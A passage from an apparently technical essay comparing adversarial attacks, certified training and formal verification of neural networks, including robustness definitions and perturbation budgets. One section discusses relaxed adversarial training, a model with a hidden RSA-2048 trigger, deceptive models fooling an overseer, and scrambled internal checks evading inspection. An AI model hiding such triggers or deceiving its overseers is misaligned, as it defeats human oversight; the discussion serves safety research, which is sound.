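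The second premise is harder to dispute. Expressive losses such as MTL-IBP go from the attack's loss to the proven bound as one weight changes. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, merged training and verification in another way. They trained a second network, the verifier, alongside the classifier. It reads the classifier's activations and the correct label, and its outputs determine an upper bound $\zeta$ on how badly any permitted input can violate the property. Both networks minimise

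$$(1-\kappa)\,\ell + \kappa \log(1+\zeta),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss and $\kappa$ sets the balance. Each step tightens the bound and also makes the classifier easier to verify, so there is no moment at which training stops and verification starts.

But even though the losses form a continuous family, that shows little about what we can conclude from them, because a mixed loss is generally not an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Certified accuracy also tends to change gradually as the weight changes, but only because it counts the images for which the verifier has a proof, and for each image it either has one or doesn't.

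### What exhaustive testing would take

The third premise is true. If a tester runs the network on every input in a finite set and gets the correct label each time, this proves that the network is correct on that set. There are only finitely many 8-bit images of a given size, so exhaustive testing is possible in principle for image classifiers, and it is practical for very small sets.

Suppose an attacker may change one pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph to any colour. The photograph has 1,024 pixels and the file format allows about 16.8 million colours, so there are 17.2 billion possible images. At 100,000 images per second, a tester could check them all in two days. If the attacker may change two pixels, there are about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ images, and checking them all at the same rate would take 47 million years.

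The usual max-norm ball contains far more images, even at the smallest budget an image file can record. At 1/255, each of the photograph's 3,072 colour values can stay the same, rise by one step or fall by one step. That gives $3^{3072}$, or roughly $10^{1465}$, images. A computer that had checked a billion billion images per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$.

Dreossi and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Huang and colleagues that replaces the neighbourhood of an input with a finite grid and uses a solver to search the grid exhaustively. This can improve on enumeration because the solver can rule out whole groups of points together, without running the network on each one.

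Exhaustive testing is also hard to treat as the end of a gradual scale. A tester who has checked all but one of the $10^{1465}$ images in the ball still hasn't proved the claim about every image, because the last one could be a counterexample.

The best reply is that a test can cover more than the one input it uses if we know how fast the output can change. Take the two-neuron network from earlier, with margin $3.5 - \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. Whichever ReLUs are on, moving each input by at most $r$ changes the margin by at most $2r$. A single test at $(0,0)$ gives a margin of 3.5, so the margin stays positive for every budget below $3.5/2 = 1.75$, which in this example is the exact limit. Brau and colleagues describe networks that use the same principle. A function's Lipschitz constant is the limit on how fast it can change, and if a classifier's constant is known, one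 run of the network gives both a label and a radius within which that label is guaranteed not to change.

The hard part is then proving that the constant is valid. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid constant, but usually one that is far too large. For the two-neuron network it gives 4 instead of 2, which lowers the guaranteed radius to 0.875, the same as with IBP. Another method in the survey by Dreossi and colleagues estimates the constant from gradients at sampled points. This can give a more realistic number, but it may be too low because the sample can miss the steepest point. So a few tests can prove a claim about a whole ball only when combined with a proven constant, which tests alone cannot provide.

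### The argument for a difference in kind

This argument has four premises:

1. A failed search does not establish a claim about every input.
2. Attacks and relaxations err in opposite directions.
3. A training procedure is not a judgement about a finished network.
4. A correct proof still holds after someone invents a new attack.

One objection to the first is that people often rely, reasonably, on searches that find no counterexample. Programmers do so in property-based testing. As Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) explain in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, the programmer states a range of inputs and a property that should hold for all of them, and a program generates inputs and looks for a counterexample. They call this a "lightweight formal method". The claim covers every input in the range, as a verifier's would, but the evidence comes only from the inputs tested.

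A failed search is evidence that no counterexample exists, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a counterexample if there was one, and nobody knows this for a large network. Repeating the search adds little evidence if the failures share a cause. Carlini and colleagues found that their attack's failures were correlated. When it did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly for many of the others. In the most extreme cases, the gradient had initially led away from the nearest adversarial example for most targets.

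An attack can underestimate the worst-case loss, while a sound relaxation can overestimate it. The direction of the error matters little when measuring that loss, since an attack that comes within 0.1 of it is just as informative as a bound that does. But the direction matters for a claim about every input. If the lowest margin an attack finds is 0.01, the true worst margin may still be negative, whereas a lower bound of 0.01 from a sound relaxation proves that the network is robust.

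Nor does a proof need a more careful search. Dvijotham and colleagues have a neural network guess the numbers that define the bound, which they call dual variables, and any guess gives a valid bound. The two-neuron network shows why. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$, the inputs to the two ReLUs, take any values between $-2\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$, even values that don't match $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. Then add $\lambda$ times each mismatch to the margin:

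$$3.5 - \text{ReLU}(z_1) - \text{ReLU}(z_2) + \lambda(z_1 - x_1 - x_2) + \lambda(z_2 - x_1 + x_2).$$

For a real input, both mismatches are zero and the expression equals the margin, so its minimum over all permitted values can't be higher than the true worst margin, whatever $\lambda$ is. For $\lambda$ between 0 and ½, the minimum is $3.5 - 4\epsilon + 2\lambda\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 1$, $\lambda = 0$ gives the IBP bound of $-0.5$ and $\lambda = ½$ gives the CROWN bound of 0.5. A bad guess of $\lambda = 1$ gives $-2.5$. All three are below the true value of 1.5, so the bad guess wastes computing time but can't make the verifier's result false.

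Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes the same point about language models that write software proofs. A model may produce nonsense, but a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Certified training complicates the third premise, which otherwise looks obvious. The training program computes valid bounds at every step, so in a sense it checks the network during training. But those bounds apply to the training images and to the weights before each update, while the finished network has different weights and its users supply different images. Lipschitz-bounded networks are a harder case, because their layers keep the network's Lipschitz constant below a known value whatever the weights are. Even then, to get the guarantee for a given image, someone must run the finished network on it and divide the margin by the constant (with a factor that depends on the norm).

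Brau and colleagues class adversarial training as a method that makes networks robust without certifying them, and formal verification as one that certifies networks without making them robust. This distinction is accurate, but it is between a way of building networks and a way of checking them. The same difference separates certified training from verification, so it cannot show that attacks and proofs differ in kind. It is fairer to compare adversarial training with certified training, and attacks with verifiers.

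### Defences that better attacks broke

The fourth premise has the most historical support. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities, seemed to stop the attacks of its day until Carlini and Wagner broke it in 2017 with a stronger optimiser. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke seven of the defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Carlini and colleagues, that was more than half of the accepted defences.

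Many of the broken defences had only made gradients useless to an attacker and had left the adversarial examples in place. Athalye and colleagues got around these defences by replacing the obstructive layers with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Brau and colleagues describe the same cycle for defences that transform the input, remove noise from it or try to detect attacks. In some cases, better settings for an old attack were enough to break the defence.

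Standard evaluations have made robust accuracy figures more reliable, but the figures can still be too high. For nearly every classifier that Croce and Hein tested, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. AutoAttack does not always find the worst case either, so the RobustBench leaderboard lists a best known estimate beside each AutoAttack score.

Not every defence without a proof fails. Adversarial training with PGD was among the strongest defences that Athalye and colleagues tested, and Reluplex was later used to prove that it made a small MNIST network more robust. But when these defences first appeared, the good and the bad ones had much the same evidence behind them, which was that known attacks had failed.

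Carlini and colleagues suggest testing a defence by proving that it works on a small network and a small dataset, since verifiers can't handle large networks. They assume that a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably fail on a small one too. This is sensible as a first filter, but it is a fairly weak argument about large networks because results on MNIST often don't carry over. For example, certified training barely reduces ordinary accuracy on MNIST but reduces it a great deal on CIFAR-10.

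A new attack can't lower certified accuracy in this way. If the proof for an image is correct, the ball contains no counterexample for the attack to find. The proof may be wrong, though, if the verifier has a bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows the proof checker Lean accepting a bogus proof because of a bug.

A more serious objection is that attackers can exploit flaws the theorem doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by the blogger kirancodes, describes testing a verified implementation of the zlib compression library with generated inputs and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run. For someone who depends on the program, this is as bad as any other overflow, but the theorem about the zlib code remained true. By contrast, when Athalye and colleagues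 broke a defence, they refuted its developers' own claim, about the same network and the same budget. A proof rules out that kind of refutation, but users still have to decide whether the proved claim covers what they need.

### Software tests turned into proofs

In conventional software, the same claim can be supported by different kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries that already had fuzz tests. These are small programs that run a library on large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes, roughly as PGD searches for inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

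The project turned 239 of these tests into formal statements about the compiled programs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a program satisfies its statement if it exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof system checked them.

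The ball around a CIFAR-10 image is tiny compared with the set of possible inputs under 64 MB, which has more than $10^{150{,}000{,}000}$ members. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions. That size does not depend on the number of inputs, because a proof that a program always checks a length before it writes to memory covers short and long files alike. This counts against the idea that a proof is just very extensive testing.

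The project also shows how many bugs a failed search can miss. OpenNET reports that the attempts at proof exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had not found, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. Claude wrote fixes for them, so some of the final proofs apply to repaired code. Adversarial training also repairs faults that a search has found, and in both cases the repair does not establish correctness until someone checks the result.

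The comparison is limited because programmers write libraries with checks and loops that a proof can follow step by step, whereas a trained network has no such structure unless its training or design supplies it. The theorems apply to single-threaded programs in a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. EconoTimes notes that they don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

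In a related experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. Even after the proof was complete, the project still used testing to compare the interpreter with the standard Python one. It ran 1.7 million random programs on both, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases.

### Hard cases

A complete verifier searching for a proof may instead return a counterexample, which is also what a successful attack returns. Anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on it, whether a verifier or an attack found it. Dvijotham and colleagues call such an input a certificate that the property does not hold.

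Suppose a developer trains a network with MTL-IBP, sees a low loss and releases it without running a verifier. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, branch and bound certified 64% of CIFAR-10 test images on a network trained this way. The network was just as robust before that run, since verification doesn't change it, but no one could have claimed a certified accuracy above zero. Without a verifier, the developer would have no better evidence of robustness than for an adversarially trained network with the same score under attack.

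A verifier that times out returns "unknown" for the whole ball, which supports no more than a failed attack does, but it may already have proved robustness for part of the ball. On the two-neuron network at $\epsilon = 1.5$, the first split of branch and bound proves robustness for every input with $x_1 + x_2 < 0$. If time ran out at that point, the verifier would already have a proof for half of the square, whereas an interrupted attack would have tested only individual points.

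A verifier that runs out of time can still serve as an attack. When Carlini and colleagues tested the ordinary MNIST network under the max norm, Reluplex timed out in 52 of 90 cases. For those cases they recorded the smallest adversarial perturbation found before the timeout. The average over all 90 cases was 0.061, compared with 0.063 for the original attack. Because it includes the unfinished cases, 0.061 is not a proven minimum, unlike the average over the 38 cases that finished.

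Counterexamples may still exist even if an attack fails after a billion random restarts. If the starts are independent, a billion failures show with 95% confidence that one restart succeeds less than about three times in a billion. This bound applies only to this particular attack on this network, and a different attack could still succeed on its first attempt. On a CIFAR-10 image, a region half as wide as the ball in each of the 3,072 directions fills only about $10^{-925}$ of the ball's volume. Random starts will essentially never land in such a region, so the attack finds it only if the gradient leads there, and Carlini and colleagues found cases where the gradient led away.

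## Whether the property trained for is the property verified

So far, robustness has meant a positive margin everywhere in the ball. Developers and verifiers don't always use that definition, and their definitions can differ from each other. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared four definitions in use and found that a network can do well on one and almost completely fail another.

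### Four definitions of robustness

Each definition sets a condition that every changed input $x'$ in the ball around $x$ must meet. Here $f$ is the network's output, $y$ is the correct class, and $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to $y$.

| Condition | Formula | Training method that targets it |
|---|---|---|
| Label ("classification robustness") | $\arg\max_j f_j(x') = y$ | Data augmentation |
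| Confidence ("strong classification robustness") | $p_y(x') \ge \eta$ | Training with logical constraints |
| Bounded change ("standard robustness") | $\lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert \le \delta$ | Adversarial training |
| Lipschitz ("Lipschitz robustness") | $\lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert \le L \lVert x' - x \rVert$ | Limits on the weights of each layer |

The label condition is the positive margin used so far. In data augmentation, the altered copies keep the original image's label. In training with logical constraints, the developer adds a penalty to the ordinary loss wherever PGD finds an input that breaks the condition. The penalty needs a gradient, but the label condition doesn't provide one because the label stays constant and then switches abruptly. The confidence condition is a substitute with a useful gradient.

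Casadio and colleagues match adversarial training with bounded change, which is questionable. The usual loss, cross-entropy, equals $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the network's confidence in the correct class. If the worst-case loss in the ball is at most $-\ln \eta$, then $p_y$ is at least $\eta$ throughout, which is the confidence condition. A perturbation that raises $p_y$ from 60% to 99% lowers the loss, so adversarial training doesn't discourage it, although the output has changed a lot.

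### Which conditions imply which

The Lipschitz condition implies bounded change with $\delta = \epsilon L$, since no perturbation in the ball is larger than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $L = 10$, the output can change by at most 1. Bounded change does not imply the Lipschitz condition, because it sets the same limit for every perturbation in the ball, however small. If the output jumps by 0.5 when a pixel changes by 0.001, the jump is within the bound $\delta = 1$, but the Lipschitz condition allows it only if $L$ is at least 500.

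The confidence condition implies the label condition if $\eta$ is above 0.5, because no other class can then have a higher probability. The implication fails at $\eta = 0.4$, where a network that gives the correct class 45% and another class 50% meets the confidence condition but predicts the wrong label.

Neither bounded change nor the label condition implies the other. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with an unclear digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% confidence. A perturbation that lowers this confidence to 49% and changes the label to 9 barely changes the output. Raising the confidence to 91% changes the output much more but keeps the label at 7.

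A bound on how much the scores change can guarantee that the label stays the same if the margin is large enough. If no score can move by more than $\delta$, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most $2\delta$, so a margin above $2\delta$ guarantees the same label. The same bound can therefore guarantee the label for an image with a large margin but not for one with a small margin.

The conditions also differ in whether they can hold for all inputs at once. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that a network can almost never keep its label fixed within $\epsilon$ of every possible input, because inputs near the border between two classes have neighbours on the other side. The Lipschitz condition can hold everywhere, and the choice of $\epsilon$ then makes no difference. The label condition can be contradictory even on a finite set of images, because if the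 $\epsilon$-balls around two images with different labels overlap, any image in the overlap would need both labels.

### Training for one condition and verifying another

Casadio and colleagues trained small networks for different conditions and checked each network against three of them. The training data were Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing, and a ten-class set of German traffic signs. Each network had a hidden layer of 30 neurons. They verified the networks with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, using the max norm with $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 10$, $L = 10$ and $\eta = 0.52$. The table gives the share of 200 test images that met each condition, with clothing first and traffic signs second.

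| Training target | Label | Bounded change | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy only | 1.5% / 0.5% | 0.5% / 0.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Confidence | 2.0% / 1.0% | 1.0% / 0.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Bounded change | 2.0% / 3.0% | 65.8% / 24.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Lipschitz | 34.0% / 4.5% | 100.0% / 97.0% | 0% / 0% |

On clothing images, the network trained for bounded change met that condition on about two thirds of the images but kept the correct label on only 2%. This can happen because a tolerance of $\delta = 10$ lets each score change by up to 10, which is enough to close a gap of 20 between two scores. A proof of bounded change therefore guarantees the label only if the margin is above 20.

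Casadio and colleagues conclude that developers should train for a stronger condition than the one they want to verify, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Training for the confidence condition, which implies the label condition, raised the label result from 1.5% to 2.0% on clothing images and from 0.5% to 1.0% on sign images, a gain of one image out of 200 in each case.

Lipschitz training did much better, but its limit on output change was ten times tighter. At $L = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it penalised any change above 1, while training for bounded change tolerated changes up to 10. Verification then used the limit of 10 for both. The tighter training limit may account for most of Lipschitz training's advantage. Training another network for bounded change with $\delta = 1$ would have tested this.

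No network met the Lipschitz condition on any image, even when trained for it. Casadio and colleagues describe this condition as not yet feasible for verifiers such as Marabou. A developer can avoid the problem by using one of the Lipschitz-bounded networks that Brau and colleagues describe, which meet the condition by design and so need no solver.

The mismatch also appeared under attack, so differences in how easy the networks are to verify don't fully explain it. Training for confidence didn't help against attacks that tried to change the output by more than $\delta$, and training for bounded change didn't reliably help against attacks on confidence. Casadio and colleagues found that 100% of random samples met the bounded-change condition and more than 98% met the confidence condition, so random sampling would not have revealed the mismatch.

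Sometimes the verifier's limitations determine which property gets checked. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) aimed for Lipschitz robustness but checked a form of bounded change around the training points. The limit it checked was $L/\epsilon$, whereas the Lipschitz condition implies a limit of $\epsilon L$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the checked limit would be 100 times looser than the implied one. A counterexample to the checked property also refutes the Lipschitz condition, but a proof of the checked property does not show that the Lipschitz condition holds.

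### A stable answer can be wrong

The bounded-change and Lipschitz conditions compare the network's output on a perturbed input with its output on the original input, not with the correct answer. A network that gives the same scores to every image therefore satisfies both conditions, with $\delta = 0$ and $L = 0$, but is right only 10% of the time on ten equally common classes.

The label and confidence conditions use the correct answer, so they apply only to inputs that are already labelled. Certified accuracy is measured this way on a test set. After release there are no labels, and a certificate for a new image shows only that small changes won't alter the network's answer. Brau and colleagues point out that if the network is confidently wrong, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certifying correctness would require the right answer at the time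 of use, and they say that no current method comes close to this.

A test set can still show roughly how often stable answers are correct. Suppose a verifier finds that the network's answers are stable on 680 of 1,000 test images, and 640 of those 680 answers are correct. Then about 94% of stable answers on similar images should be correct. But this is an estimate from a sample and isn't part of the proof for any single image.

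Casadio and colleagues think developers should separate stability from correctness in training too. Some penalties compare the network's output on a changed image with the true label, so they penalize even a stable network if its answer is wrong. Casadio and colleagues recommend comparing that output with the network's current output on the original image, so that the penalty measures only stability, leaving correctness to the ordinary loss.

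### Properties that nobody can write as a formula

Many of the failures developers most want to prevent have no formula like the ones above. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) used "avoid injuries" as its test task. A language model suggested ways to continue a text, and a classifier was supposed to filter out harmful ones. People used a software tool to help them find texts that the classifier got wrong, and the developers trained it on those failures. This works without a definition of "injury" as long as people can recognise one in a text, whereas a verifier would need a definition that covers every possible text.

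Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a broader target, "acceptable" behaviour. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, adopts his two requirements for it:

- If a model always behaves acceptably and performs well on average, its developers can be satisfied.
- Requiring acceptable behaviour in every case doesn't make a hard task much harder.

Acceptable behaviour is a much lower standard than good performance. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing interesting. Hubinger suggests the standard might include not deceiving people, or corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction. A misclassified photograph counts against certified accuracy but would usually be acceptable. The worst-case requirement applies only to acceptability, while ordinary training handles average performance.

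### Relaxed adversarial training

In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary has to produce an input that causes a failure, but it can't produce some inputs during training, such as a detailed record of events that haven't happened yet. Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe the situation instead. Hubinger calls the description a pseudo-input and treats it as a statement $\alpha$ that is true or false of each input, such as "the input contains a news report from 2030".

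A description can cause false alarms, as a verifier's relaxation can, because it may fit inputs that nobody can produce or that don't exist. Christiano therefore required that a good model can easily behave acceptably on every permitted description, and that an adversary can easily find a description that exposes a bad model. He allows descriptions such as "an input that contains X", but not ones that specify the failure itself, such as inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone, because no model could pass them.

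Hubinger's version replaces this ban with probabilities. It works as follows:

1. The developer builds an overseer that is more capable than the model $M$, for example a person who can consult $M$ while answering questions.
2. The overseer looks for a description $\alpha$ of a situation in which $M$ is likely to behave unacceptably.
3. The overseer estimates how likely $\alpha$ is to be true of an input $x$ in real use, and how likely $M$ is to behave unacceptably if it is.
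4. The product of the two estimates becomes a penalty, and training reduces it.

If $C(M,x)$ means that $M$ behaves unacceptably on $x$, the penalty is

$$L_M = P_M\big(\alpha(x)\big) \cdot P_M\big(C(M,x) \mid \alpha(x)\big).$$

For example, if a described situation occurs once in 10,000 uses and $M$ would behave unacceptably in half of those uses, the penalty is 0.00005. Far-fetched descriptions now get little weight. The adversary may even propose "an input on which $M$ behaves unacceptably". The probability that $M$ behaves unacceptably on such an input is 1, so the only difficulty is estimating how often such inputs occur.

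With exact probabilities, the product can never exceed the overall probability of unacceptable behaviour, just as the loss found by an attack can never exceed the worst-case loss. The two probabilities are equal if $\alpha$ covers every input that causes a failure. Hubinger's condition also requires $\alpha$ to cover no other inputs, but including harmless ones doesn't change the product. The parallel with attacks doesn't hold in practice, because the overseer can only guess these probabilities and may guess too high or too low.

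### The RSA-2048 example

Christiano's best-known example shows why descriptions can succeed where input search fails. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. Nobody has published those factors.

A smaller number shows how the trigger works. Suppose the model multiplies two numbers from its input and misbehaves if the product is 3,233 and neither number is 1. An adversary who tries to divide 3,233 by each prime in turn finds the triggering input, 53 and 61, at the sixteenth prime, 53. For RSA-2048, each prime has about 300 digits, so this search would never finish, though the model still needs only one multiplication to check a pair. Gradients don't help the adversary either, because every wrong pair leads to the same good behaviour. The two-neuron network had a flat region like this, but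 here it covers almost the whole input space.

An overseer who finds the multiplication inside the model can also easily write the description, "the input contains two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048," and predict the result without factoring anything. We know such an input exists because mathematicians can prove that a number isn't prime without finding its factors.

A sound verifier would not certify that this model always behaves well, because the claim is false. But it couldn't produce a counterexample without the factors, so it would return "unknown", as it might for many harmless models. It could correctly certify good behavior in small balls around ordinary inputs, but this wouldn't reveal the bad behavior, since none of those balls contains the factors.

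Hubinger also suggests combining descriptions with proof by using a theorem prover as the adversary. The prover would show that if $\alpha$ is true, some input makes the model behave unacceptably. For the RSA-2048 model, $\alpha$ could be the statement that RSA-2048 isn't prime. This would prove failure without giving a counterexample, which none of the verifiers discussed so far does.

For some triggers, nobody knows whether a matching input exists. Hubinger's example in 2019 was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has since proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude. If so, a model built in 2019 with this trigger would have passed every input search at the time, but a user could now set it off by pasting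 in the proof.

The same has happened with a smaller, 270-digit number from the factoring contest. Weis (2026) published its factors in *RSA-896*, having found them with Claude in September. The computation took ten days and about 30 years of graphics-processor time, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Anyone can now copy the factors from a web page. Rumours spread in late November that an AI company had also broken RSA-2048, but *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) found no public evidence for them as of 5 December. If someone does publish the factors of RSA-2048, the example will still work with a longer number.

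### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Result for the RSA-2048 model |
|---|---|---|
| Input search | An input that the adversary can produce, and a failure that someone can recognise | Finds no failure |
| Verification | A formal specification, and bounds tight enough for a proof | "Unknown" |
| Pseudo-inputs | A judge who can predict how the model would behave in a described situation | Can expose the trigger, if the judge understands the model |

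Pseudo-inputs avoid the hard tasks of producing the input and writing a specification, but they provide weaker evidence. Anyone can check a counterexample or a formal proof, but a judge's verdict that a model would misbehave in some situation may come without an input to run the model on, and a verdict that it would behave well isn't a proof.

### Objections to relaxed adversarial training

Hubinger regards transparency, the ability to understand what happens inside a model, as the core problem. Without it, the overseer can't find a multiplication hidden among billions of weights, and a model could carry out the same check in a deliberately scrambled form. He proposes that the overseer be uncertain by default, so that an opaque model receives a high penalty, much as a sound verifier returns "unknown" when its bounds are loose.

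This makes it harder for a bad model to pass, but it creates the same difficulty that certified training has with image classifiers. Developers have to find a good model that the overseer can recognise as good and that still performs well. Hubinger calls this the most critical condition. On CIFAR-10, making networks certifiable greatly reduced their ordinary accuracy. Nobody knows how much performance a language model would lose if training made it transparent enough for the overseer to recognise it as good.

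Another objection is that the method is circular, because the overseer consults the model it is judging, and a deceptive model may give deceptive advice. Hubinger proposes keeping people involved, at least at the start, and using an earlier version of the model that the developers already trust. If the overseer finds a problem, it can search the saved versions to find where the problem began, and the developers can retrain from just before that point. This plan is reasonable as long as the model can't learn to fool the trusted version between two checks, but it provides no protection if the trusted version was already bad.

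There may also be no trigger to find yet. A model might behave well now but act differently if it had more time to reason or learned something new about its situation. Hubinger lists this as a hard case because the overseer would have to predict what the model would conclude in circumstances neither has encountered.

Readers of Hubinger's post worried that training against the overseer's judgement would teach a model to look acceptable and so make its failures harder to see. Hubinger replied that the judgement only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, the risk is ordinary overfitting, which he thought was solvable.

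That reply seems too optimistic. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that when one model provides the feedback for training another, exploiting the first model's errors becomes part of the training objective. The article notes that gradient descent alone may do the exploiting. But gradient descent is enough to find adversarial examples for image classifiers, so a judge can be fooled without any deception by the model.

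Later work has tried to reduce the dependence on a judge. In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes the model's internal activations directly, in the hope of causing the bad behaviour without the input that would trigger it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is working on mathematical descriptions of the algorithms inside a model, which developers could use to detect deception and train against it. This programme still needs what ARC calls "something to align to", a mathematically defined function that scores the model's outputs, even if the function is too slow to use in practice. Such a function would provide the specification that a verifier lacks. A proof would then show that the model's outputs score well, but people would still have to judge whether a high score means acceptable behaviour.

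## How the budget for input changes is chosen

For any robustness property, someone has to decide how large a change the network should resist, because neither PGD nor a verifier can determine this number. A guarantee that covers only very small changes is of little use, but too large a budget requires the network to give the same answer to images that people would label differently.

### Where the usual image budgets came from

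The budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 come from Mądry and colleagues. They wanted the permitted changes to capture "perceptual similarity", and they took the max-norm ball from earlier work by Goodfellow and colleagues. They didn't derive either number from tests of what people can see, and they left better measures of similarity to future research.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal et al., 2018) used budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 for certified training on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on ImageNet64. TinyImageNet images are the same size as those in ImageNet64, and 1/255 is now the usual budget for them too.

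| Dataset and max-norm budget | Share of the brightness range | Whole brightness steps (of 255) | Largest Euclidean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 30% | 76 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3.1% | 8 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.8% | 2 | 0.43 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.4% | 1 | 0.43 |

MNIST allows a budget as large as 0.3 because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. An attack can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so a network can undo the change to those pixels by rounding each one to black or white. This doesn't work for colour photographs, which have many pixel values in between.

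If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the task becomes impossible at a budget of 0.5 per pixel, because an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues made this point about an earlier paper, which reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 and so must have used too weak an attack.

### The same number in two norms

A budget has no meaning without its norm. For a perturbation $\delta$ of $n$ pixels,

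$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

The two norms are equal if only one pixel changes. They differ by the full factor of $\sqrt{n}$ if every pixel changes by the same amount. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so the factor is 28.

With a max-norm budget of 0.3, an attacker can change every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.3, which is a Euclidean change of $28 \times 0.3 = 8.4$. With a Euclidean budget of 0.3, the attacker can change one pixel by 0.3 or all of them by about 0.011, which is less than three brightness steps. A proof for a max-norm budget of 0.3 therefore also covers a Euclidean budget of 0.3, but a proof for that Euclidean budget covers max-norm changes only up to about 0.011.

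Mądry and colleagues also attacked their MNIST network with Euclidean budgets of up to 4.5. A budget of 4.5 is enough to change every pixel by 0.16, or to turn 20 pixels from black to white, since $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$. They noted that changes of this size could confuse even a person. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

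The two smallest budgets in the table are also equal when converted to Euclidean distance. A TinyImageNet photograph has four times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 photograph, so half the max-norm budget allows the same Euclidean change.

### Grounds for choosing a budget

Researchers originally kept perturbations small so that people wouldn't notice them. Johnson and Rim (2026) argue in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* that conventional budgets allow changes well past the point where people would notice. They are clearly right about MNIST, where a digit made of 100 white pixels on black has a Euclidean norm of 10 and the usual budget lets an attacker add a change of norm 8.4.

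Johnson and Rim instead set the budget as a fraction of the image's Euclidean norm. At their budget of 0.02, the change to this digit could have a norm of at most 0.2, or 0.007 per pixel if spread evenly. Small budgets also suit their training method, which matches adversarial training with three PGD steps only for budgets up to 0.02.

Sensor noise is a more practical basis, but a norm ball describes it poorly. Suppose a camera adds independent Gaussian noise to each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph. A max-norm budget of three standard deviations would contain the noise in only about one photograph in 4,000, because at least one value nearly always changes by more than that. A budget of five standard deviations would contain it in 99.8% of photographs. But that ball also includes every adversarial perturbation within the same limit, and Brau and colleagues point out that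 small adversarial perturbations rarely occur by chance. A proof for the whole ball would therefore cover almost all the noise, but a counterexample found in the ball might never occur in use.

In some applications, the budget can be based on the physics of the problem. Johnson and Rim cite a network that predicts tsunami heights from measurements of the ground. Its developers counted an input as adversarial if a 0.5% change in the measurements altered the predicted height by 30%. This was reasonable because the physical process is stable, so such a small change in the ground shouldn't have such a large effect.

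Researchers often choose a budget that current methods can handle. On ImageNet64, Gowal and colleagues certified only 6.13% of images at a budget of 1/255, and a larger budget would have lowered that percentage further.

Nobody can derive the right budget for most image tasks, so it makes sense to check whether the conclusions depend on the one chosen. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses a budget of 4/255 and repeats the main comparison at 8/255. The robust networks were slightly less accurate at the larger budget, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

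### Training at a different budget from the one verified

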